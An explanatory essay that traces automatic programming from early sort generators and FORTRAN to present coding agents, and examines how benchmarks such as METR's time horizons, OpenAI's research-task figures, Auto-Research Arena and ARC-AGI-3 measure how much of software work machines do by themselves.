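A theorem prover can prove in two steps that every list x has a sorted version y. If x is empty, y is the empty list. Otherwise, the prover sets aside the first number, assumes that the rest can be sorted, and inserts the first number where it belongs. Given the list 7, 3, 5, the program extracted from this proof sorts 3 and 5, then inserts 7 after them. A proof that split the list into small and large numbers would give a different and usually faster program. Green's system derived a short sorting program in 1969, although he had supplied it with facts about inserting an item into a sorted list.

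Finally, suppose somebody asks a coding agent in plain English to sort the customers by name. The user hasn't specified where the customers are listed, whether to sort by first name or surname, or what to do with blank entries. The agent will probably find the file and call the programming language's built-in sorting function, which uses a method people wrote years ago. But Python's standard order puts capital letters before lower-case ones, so "Zhang" comes before "adams". A good agent will allow for this or ask what the user wants; otherwise, the user may not notice the problem for months.

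| Decision | Machine code | FORTRAN | Logical specification | English request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which memory cells to use | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Which sorting method to use | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| What counts as "in order" | Person | Person | Person | Machine, unless told |
| Which list to sort | Person | Person | Person | Shared |
| Whether to sort it at all | Person | Person | Person | Person |

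The decisions did not always pass to the machine in this order. Betty Holberton finished a sort generator for UNIVAC in 1951, which Hopper called the first major automatic routine to be completed. A user specified details such as the size of each item and the position of the word to sort by, and the generator produced the sorting routine. Its users could leave the method to the machine six years before FORTRAN, but only for sorting.

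### Parnas's verdict

Parnas gave the best-known verdict on automatic programming in 1985, while arguing that nobody could build trustworthy software for the missile defence system the United States was planning. He concluded that the term "always has been a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time (quoted in Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023, *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*).

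Parnas argued that writing a description that spells out a method is already programming, and that a program generated from a description without a method will usually be hopelessly inefficient. For example, a system that took the sorting specification literally might try every arrangement of the list, and 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. Parnas added that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs. For missile defence, they also lacked the information to write a specification they could trust.

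The verdict fits assemblers, Hopper's compilers and FORTRAN very well. Coding agents escape the dilemma, because a short request with no method in it can now produce an efficient program. Calling English a higher-level programming language is also a stretch. A FORTRAN program has a fairly definite meaning, which the compiler has to preserve, so programmers rarely needed to read the machine code it produced. A request in English leaves much of the program's behaviour open, and an agent may settle it differently if asked twice, so developers usually keep and review the code an agent writes instead of keeping only the request. But Parnas's remarks about mistaken specifications and missing information still apply.

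### The six myths of Rich and Waters

Rich and Waters had worked since the 1970s on the Programmer's Apprentice, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project to build an assistant for programmers. In 1988 they described an idealised "cocktail party" version of automatic programming, in which a user writes a brief requirement and a machine with knowledge only of programming does everything else. They listed six myths behind this idea and repeated the list in 1992.

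| Claim they called a myth | Their objection | Does the objection still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs no knowledge of the user's field | It cannot understand a brief request without it | Yes, but models now have much of this knowledge |
| One system can serve end users in every field without human help | It would have to be an expert in everything | Largely overtaken |
| Requirements can be complete | There is always more to specify | Yes |
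| The user writes the requirement, then the machine writes the program | Users work out what they want as they see versions | Yes |
| There will be no more programming | People will have to debug and maintain the new descriptions | Partly |
| There will be no more large programming projects | People will use the savings to build larger systems | So far |

The first objection explains why coding agents work as well as they do. Barstow, studying software that interprets measurements from oil wells, had similarly concluded in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* that knowledge of the field seemed at least as important as skill in deduction or programming. Language models pick up a great deal of such knowledge from their training text, so a user who asks for an invoice does not need to explain what an invoice is.

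The same breadth undermines the second objection. Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that AI was close to being expert in every field, and thought it was far from being able to converse in natural language. They concluded that designers had to give up one of three aims: serving people who cannot program, covering every field, or doing without human help. Current agents achieve all three on many small jobs, but METR's study of project maintainers showed that they often still need a reviewer on larger ones.

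The objection about complete requirements has held up best. Rich and Waters used the example of a cash machine. A user can easily say that a customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount, but a complete requirement would also have to cover the layout of every screen, fraud by bank staff, response times, and every possible fault in the machine or the telephone line. They thought a system should instead make a "good-faith effort" to fill in what the user had left out. Coding agents do roughly this, which makes requests much more useful even though they are still incomplete.

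They also saw informality as an advantage, since people can begin with a description that is almost right and keep correcting it. People now work with agents in much the same way, so the work seldom ends with the first request.

Rich and Waters based their fifth point on spreadsheets, which let people do calculations without hiring a programmer but became as hard to maintain as programs. Developers now have a similar problem with the files of standing instructions that they write for their agents and revise when the agents misbehave. Rich and Waters expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners, which still leave their owner a lot of work, than self-cleaning ovens, which need only the push of a button. But the oven is now the better comparison for jobs like renaming 500 photographs, where someone can ask for a program, run it once and delete it, with nothing to maintain.

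### Predictions that programmers would soon be unnecessary

In February 1981 the magazine *Personal Computer World* introduced a British program and suggested it might be the last one a human being would ever write. Its creator, David James, named it The Last One for that reason. In *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) reported that the program could turn a design into 100 to 200 lines of the programming language BASIC in five or six minutes, with no bugs. He wrote that people who only coded programs would have to change jobs, but he did not expect mass unemployment because he thought cheaper software would create a much larger market.

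The user described the files, then built a flow chart by choosing from menus. The program prompted the user for any missing details and generated the code. To sort a Christmas card list, a user had to open the file, set a pointer to its start, sort it, then specify a loop that read and printed each name until the file ended. Sorting took a single menu choice, but the user still had to understand loops and jumps.

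Tebbutt's claim that the programs had no bugs was also narrower than it seemed, because he explained that if a program did not work properly, the fault would lie in the logic of the user's design. Hopper had said almost the same about her compilers in 1955. *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981) added that the early versions joined pre-written modules, and that James later replaced these with a system that generated the code itself.

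The Last One was a useful aid for writing business programs such as stock control, but it was much less suited to games or word processors and did not come close to replacing other software. In 1999, Work Study's *The last one* asked whether anyone remembered the program.

Similar predictions continued in the 1980s. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher, reproduces a headline from 4 September 1987 in which the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming "a profession with no future". The article quoted a specialist, Ezra Ben-Kochav, who said new languages and program generators had halved development times. He also cited American studies showing that fewer students were choosing computer science.

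The essay compares such predictions with US employment figures. In 2000 the US had about 700,000 computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, and about as many software developers, who also design the software. By 2019 it had 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. The predictions were therefore partly right about coding as a separate job but wrong about the profession as a whole, which grew.

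We can learn little from these figures about present agents, which did not exist in 2019. The essay also says the number of people who program has never stopped rising, but its figure for 2024, about 1.7 million developers, is no higher than in 2019. Officials changed the classification between those years, so the two numbers may not be comparable, but they provide no evidence of recent growth.

The best-known recent prediction came from the computer scientist Matt Welsh. In *The End of Programming*, published around the end of 2022, he wrote that most computer scientists were "dinosaurs waiting for the meteor to hit" and predicted that people would stop writing programs and train AI models to do the work directly. Daniel Yellin replied in *The Premature Obituary of Programming* that AI would make programmers more productive without replacing them. So far, each has been partly right. AI models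 now write a great deal of code and people write less, but programs remain, and most of what the models write is ordinary code in languages such as Python.

Some of the sceptics' arguments are also out of date. In 2023, Mohammadi and colleagues argued that AI could contribute only small programs or limited adaptations of a standard product. Models have since gone beyond that by repairing large codebases, such as those in SWE-bench.

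### Whether coding agents are a real break

The main reason to think this time is different is that agents make design choices. Hopper's compilers left most of the analysis and planning to people, and if a FORTRAN programmer left a step out of the method, the compiler could not supply it. Given two sentences about a booking system, an agent will choose how to store the data, what the screens should contain and what happens when two people want the same room. It can then run the program, read the error messages and fix its mistakes. The user does not have to draw a flow chart or know what a loop is. Some earlier systems, such as Holberton's generator, could also spare the user such decisions, but each handled only a narrow kind of task. Machines can now do much of the work that Hopper counted in the 85%.

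The case for continuity is that people still have to work out what they need. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish three gaps: between what users need and what they mean to ask for, between what they mean and what they write, and between what they write and how the model interprets it. Better models mostly narrow the third gap. They can help with the other two by asking questions, but only if the user knows the answers. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, whose author uses a coding agent daily, describes the agent's most valuable contribution as a command that makes him state his assumptions before it builds anything.

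That essay goes too far when it calls deciding "the part nobody has automated", because an agent that chooses how to treat blank names or double bookings has decided how the program will behave. Unwritten knowledge and unsettled preferences are still harder to hand over. Rich and Waters described a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a vague request, an accountant turns it into detailed requirements, an analyst turns those into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. An agent can now do most of the programmer's work, much of the analyst's and some of the accountant's.

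Hopper's payroll request is therefore now feasible. An agent can write a payroll program from a short description, look up the tax rates and choose how to round the pennies. But if the manager promised the night shift a bonus and told nobody in the office, the pay will still be wrong.

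## Measuring how much software machines write by themselves

An agent that looks up the tax rates for a payroll program has done more of the work than one that receives them in a table, even if both write the same code. Coding tests also differ in how much information they provide, so we can't learn much about automation from a score unless we know what people gave the system at the start.

| What the system receives | What success can show | What it leaves open |
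|---|---|---|
| A description of one function, with tests to check it | The system can turn a precise description into working code | Whether it could have planned the whole program |
| A bug report and the existing code | It can find its way around a large program and repair it | Whether it could have designed the program or noticed the fault |
| A goal with a score | It can choose its own methods and learn from the results | Whether it would have chosen a sensible goal |
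| Only a need | It can decide what to build | How good the result is, unless experts agree |

### From a single function to an unmet need

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, gives the system the most help. In one problem, the system must write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The prompt contains the function's name, its inputs, a one-sentence description and two worked examples. Whoever wrote the problem had already reduced the programming to a task small enough to describe in a sentence, and Hopper would have counted that work as planning.

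A bug report leaves more for the system to work out. In SWE-bench, the benchmark that includes the Django repair, the model has to find which of many files to change. A high score is decent evidence that an agent can maintain software when people report the faults. It is weaker evidence that the agent could build such software, because developers have already settled the project's structure and conventions.

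When a system is given a goal and a score, nobody tells it what to change. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR used the contest to compare the cost of human and machine progress. METR estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed, which comes to roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

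METR then had six models try to improve on a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run. For each model it estimated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is the better buy only below that budget. The estimates ran from $0 to $3,300. METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, the test shows that an agent can be good value for the first improvements and poor value for later ones, which a pass mark would not reveal.

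Few tests give a system only a need to meet, because somebody then has to judge whatever it produces. METR tried this in November 2026 by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which required them to decide what was worth measuring as well as how to measure it. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar lack of judgement in agents that received only a research question.

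Progress on the easier kinds of test may be a poor guide to progress on the harder ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for signs that capabilities had begun to improve faster and found an acceleration on three measures. These were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

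Percentage scores on different tests are hard to compare. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts many kinds of task on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, where possible by timing people who complete it. The AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

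The curve is logistic, meaning that it has a flattened S shape, and METR fits it against the logarithm of task length. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(H/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a k of 0.6. For a 4-hour task, H/t is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2. The exponent is −1.2, e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, and p is 1/1.30, or 77%.

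| Length of task for a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The same agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 3.2 hours. Three hours could be a fair description of its horizon for users who need reliable work, though those who can easily discard failures might prefer the 16-hour figure.

A 16-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. The agent may finish or fail in a few minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how much of the design people left to the agent. A 16-hour task with exact instructions and an automatic score may require fewer decisions about what to build than a vague request that a person could handle in an hour.

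### How much the estimates depend on METR's choices

The measured time horizon depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, it acknowledged that it had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. The best agents were also succeeding on most of the tasks, so there were too few long tasks to determine the length at which those agents succeed half the time. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

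The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts at each task, which leaves out people who gave up or got it wrong, and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the failed attempts made the tasks look harder for people and raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

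The trend held up much better. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that stretches all the horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short.

### METR's results in November 2026

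METR responded to the shortage of long tasks by adding harder and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

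The choice of curve cannot explain away these large gains, but they come mainly from tasks that METR's staff had already defined and could score. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level. They failed to design a useful evaluation, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people when METR asked them to rate philosophical arguments. According to the full title of METR's post, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A practical reason is that calibrating a 30-hour task requires paying several specialists for most of a week each, and some of them will fail at it.

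### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI has measured its agents on work that its own staff gave them. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

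The researchers chose the tasks during their normal work. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each attempt had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

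Whether OpenAI has met its goal depends on how strictly one interprets "automated". The definition allows human direction, and an intern who asks for help is still useful. But if the agent succeeds after a researcher corrects its course, the researcher deserves part of the credit, and the success rate alone does not show how much.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that between March and October the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for particular tasks with its August to October figures for broader categories, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports.

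| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring processes that people had already set up. They did worst at writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though programming is supposed to be their strength. Such code has little in common with a HumanEval problem because it has to fit a large private system and run fast, and mistakes may not show up until later.

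The rise in success is hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. They may have learned which jobs the agents handle well, which would raise the rate without the agents improving. They may also have begun delegating harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

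### Why the company figures are so much lower

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

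The gap is real, but measuring it at 80% success makes it look larger. As a rough check, we can fit a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two October figures, treating the two groups of tasks as 3 and 6 hours long. On that curve, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 80% at about 17 minutes to 50% at about 2.4 hours. At 50% success, METR's highest figure of 27 hours is about 11 times the 2.4 hours estimated for OpenAI, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

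Part of the remaining difference may come from whose working time is measured. METR's figures are based on a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the specialist's time, the two sets of figures could nearly agree. We can't confirm this without timing OpenAI's researchers on METR's tasks or METR's testers on OpenAI's. The slow fall in success suggests that agents at a company often fail on short jobs for reasons other than length, such as an unclear request or not knowing something everyone in the office knows.

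OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas in its recent models had come from. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections come from a small group, but they are more informative about problem formulation than any completion rate.

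### Agents that improve AI training programs

If machines can write the software that trains other machines, the process might eventually run without people. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a small version of this. An agent receives a working program that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters, and may change the model's structure, the training method or the code that runs it. The agent tries to reduce one of nine quantities, such as the number of parameters, the memory needed or the time to produce an answer.

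A change counts only if the resulting model predicts text well enough. Chen and colleagues measure this in bits per byte, where lower is better, and set the limit at 1.05, slightly worse than the original program's score. They also limit the use of other resources, so that an agent cannot, for example, make the model smaller by using far more computation. Each search can run up to 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training.

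With Claude Opus 5, the best programs cut parameters from 50.3 million to 13.2 million and peak training memory from 44 gigabytes to under 0.4. These programs came from separate searches, so no single model achieved all the savings. The agents saved parameters partly by storing one block of the network and applying it eight times, with an adjustable strength at each pass. Human researchers had already been studying similar designs, and the agents' underlying models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure scientific novelty.

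The limit on quality strongly affected what the agents found. In shorter searches of 30 runs, a simple method that tries one change at a time reduced the model to 18.9 million parameters with the limit at 1.05. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 2.0, the same method reduced it to 0.69 million, but the resulting model was far worse at predicting text. The agent optimised whatever people asked for, and people had to decide how poor a model could be and still be useful.

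Chen and colleagues also retrained some of the winning programs for an hour to see whether the gains would last. The original program needed about 76% more text to reach the quality that one of them had reached after 30 minutes. By the end of the hour, though, the original was ahead, with 0.930 bits per byte against 0.948, because the agent had set learning to slow down early, which suits a ten-minute run but not a longer one. A new search, which used an hour of training per run and could draw on a library of the earlier discoveries, produced a model of the original size that scored 0.911, better than both.

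The harness affected the results as much as it did on SWE-bench. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, ranked first of seven methods with Claude Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6 Astra, it used on average only about 30 of its 100 experiments. A simple method that tries one change at a time came second with both models. An elaborate harness therefore adds little by itself, and the ranking of harnesses may change with the model.

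In this benchmark, people chose the starting program, the training data, the nine costs, the quality limit, the other caps and the number of experiments. They also built the evaluator, which the agents could not alter. The agents decided what to try next and wrote the code. This gave them more freedom than fixing a reported bug would, but people still did both steps of problem formulation.

OpenAI has made a bolder claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained another model by itself. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or does a particular job. It requires a starting model, training tasks, a way to score the answers and a test of whether the result is good enough. If engineers supplied all of these and Sol wrote and ran the code, the achievement is close to those in Auto-Research Arena. If Sol also chose the tasks and the scoring, it did much of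 the designer's work. "By itself" could describe either case, so nobody can compare the claim with other results without a list of what people fixed in advance.

Outsiders have had similar trouble judging Anthropic. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Naam, it estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the faster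 progress.

### Code written and software used

OpenAI wrote in its September report that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. It added that as machines take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace. Two studies of ordinary software development suggest how large this effect can be.

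*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply rubbish. However, developers can meet such a target partly by splitting one change into two. Reversals also reflect only the faults that somebody notices and decides to undo, so they would miss a working feature that nobody wanted.

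Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied whether the code reached users. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before, because developers would do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases.

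There are several possible reasons for the difference. The extra activity may be going into experiments that developers discard, or into improvements within a release that don't appear in a count of releases. Reviewing and testing may also delay finished code. Downloads depend on how much new software people need, which does not grow just because software becomes easier to write.

Download counts also leave out some of the clearest successes of automatic programming, such as a throwaway program for renaming photographs, because nobody publishes these programs. To count them, researchers would have to ask people what work they no longer do by hand.

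## Learning from material a system has never seen

When a coding agent writes a program to rename photographs, its training data probably contained hundreds of similar programs, so its success is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task. The AI researcher François Chollet used this distinction between familiar and unfamiliar tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

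Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 10,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent, provided that neither had played anything similar before. He distrusted skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill at any fixed task as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data.

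Chollet also wanted tests to include situations the system's developer had not foreseen. This matters for claims of autonomy because a developer who foresees a situation can prepare the system for it and then deserves part of the credit.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so researchers have tried to design tests that use material new to the model. They have mainly done this in three ways.

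| Source of novelty | Example | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| New games with hidden rules | ARC-AGI-3 | Training on similar games |
| Invented or altered knowledge | CL-bench | A close resemblance to real knowledge |
| Real knowledge withheld from training | talkie | Later writing that slips into the training text |

### Games that come without instructions

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Leading models now score above 90% on both, but some of that may come from practice on similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits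 and wasn't told which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, it nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits.

The foundation concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model and that developers had probably trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Such puzzles are easy to mass-produce by self-play because a program can check the answers.

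ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this.

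The designers tried to make general knowledge useless. They allowed ideas that they consider basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, but excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. A player making random moves was not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

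The foundation says that it never tells the player the objective. It does withhold each game's particular objective, but its instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model can also detect when it has completed a level. It therefore has to work out what a designer counted as winning, which is harder than following instructions but easier than deciding what would be worth doing. People at the foundation's game studio had already formulated the problem.

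### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

Suppose the human figure is 10.

| Model's actions | Human actions divided by model's | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% by the formula, 0 in practice |

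The last row needs the qualification because, to save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person. A model that would have needed 100 actions is stopped at 50 and scores zero for the level. The squaring greatly lowers the scores of models that rely on trial and error. Without it, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks.

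A model that beats the human figure can earn up to 115% on a level, which can offset a poor result on another. (The paper's printed formula would allow 132%, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, so a model that completes only the first three levels at human efficiency scores 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across all games.

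Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can take an hour to compute a single move without lowering its score, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. This follows Chollet's definition fairly closely, although the definition also includes prior experience, which nobody can measure for a commercial model.

### Who the human players were

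The foundation recruited more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco and paid them for 90-minute sessions, plus $5 for each game they solved. Participants had one attempt at each game and no instructions. At first, the foundation compared models with the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this standard depended too much on luck, because in at least one level an early guess could rule out the shortest solution. The foundation then switched to the median player, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

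The median covers only people who completed the level. If four or five did, the standard is the third-best of them. If only two did, it would be the slower of the two.

ARC Prize's slogan that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each game. On the 25 public games, which the designers made easier than the private ones, ARC Prize lists 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, or 42%. All ten players who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. The blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. However, most attempts on the public games ended before the last level.

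In *momom2's Shortform*, LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. The complaint about the human figure is fair, because a typical participant would have scored far below 100%. However, the scoring rule can't explain why the early models did so badly. A model that completed the first three levels of every six-level game, using twice as many actions as people, would have scored about 7%, so the models of March 2026 must have failed at almost everything beyond the tutorials.

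### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1%. Scores barely moved in the spring. According to Alberto, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. In July he thought the benchmark might be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued, but that happened in less than two months.

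The table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Each company's own settings are explained below.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
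| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which explains that there was time to test the model at only one of its reasoning effort levels. Several of the later figures come from the foundation's 4 December announcement, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is the only score listed for that model in ARC Prize's *Results*. Its place in the last column is inferred from the same list, which gives Gemini 4 Argon the score it got with Google's settings.

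Only a few models have this ability so far. In October, ARC Prize recorded 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. Evidently, a model can be good at working out a rule from examples it is given and still be poor at finding the examples itself.

### What the harness changed

The gap between the last two columns became the main subject of dispute about the benchmark. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only what it writes in its reply, and its private reasoning disappears after each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contrasts this with a "provider adapter", which uses features that a company offers to all its customers. For Astra, the adapter kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the older parts of a long conversation. It contained no hints about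 the games.

Playing under the standard harness is a little like playing chess when you forget your plan after every move and have only your notes to go on. A player who thinks harder can write better notes, and Astra's results fit this. It scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort and 17.5% at the low setting, though it oddly scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. On games it solved both with and without the adapter, it used about half as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter and finished more than three times as fast.

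OpenAI had already made this argument in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features and reported 38.3% instead of 7.8%. In reply, Chollet ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that every customer could use, as long as the foundation reported them along with the cost.

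The foundation had good reason to rule out the first kind. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of another game, tr87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained strategies that suited some games and not others, so the researchers had done some of the learning themselves.

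The headline of Constantin's (2026) article on the September results, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, understates the model's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and reached only 38.3%. Under the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% was also eight times Sol's score. The harness let Astra use an ability that the older model mostly lacked.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

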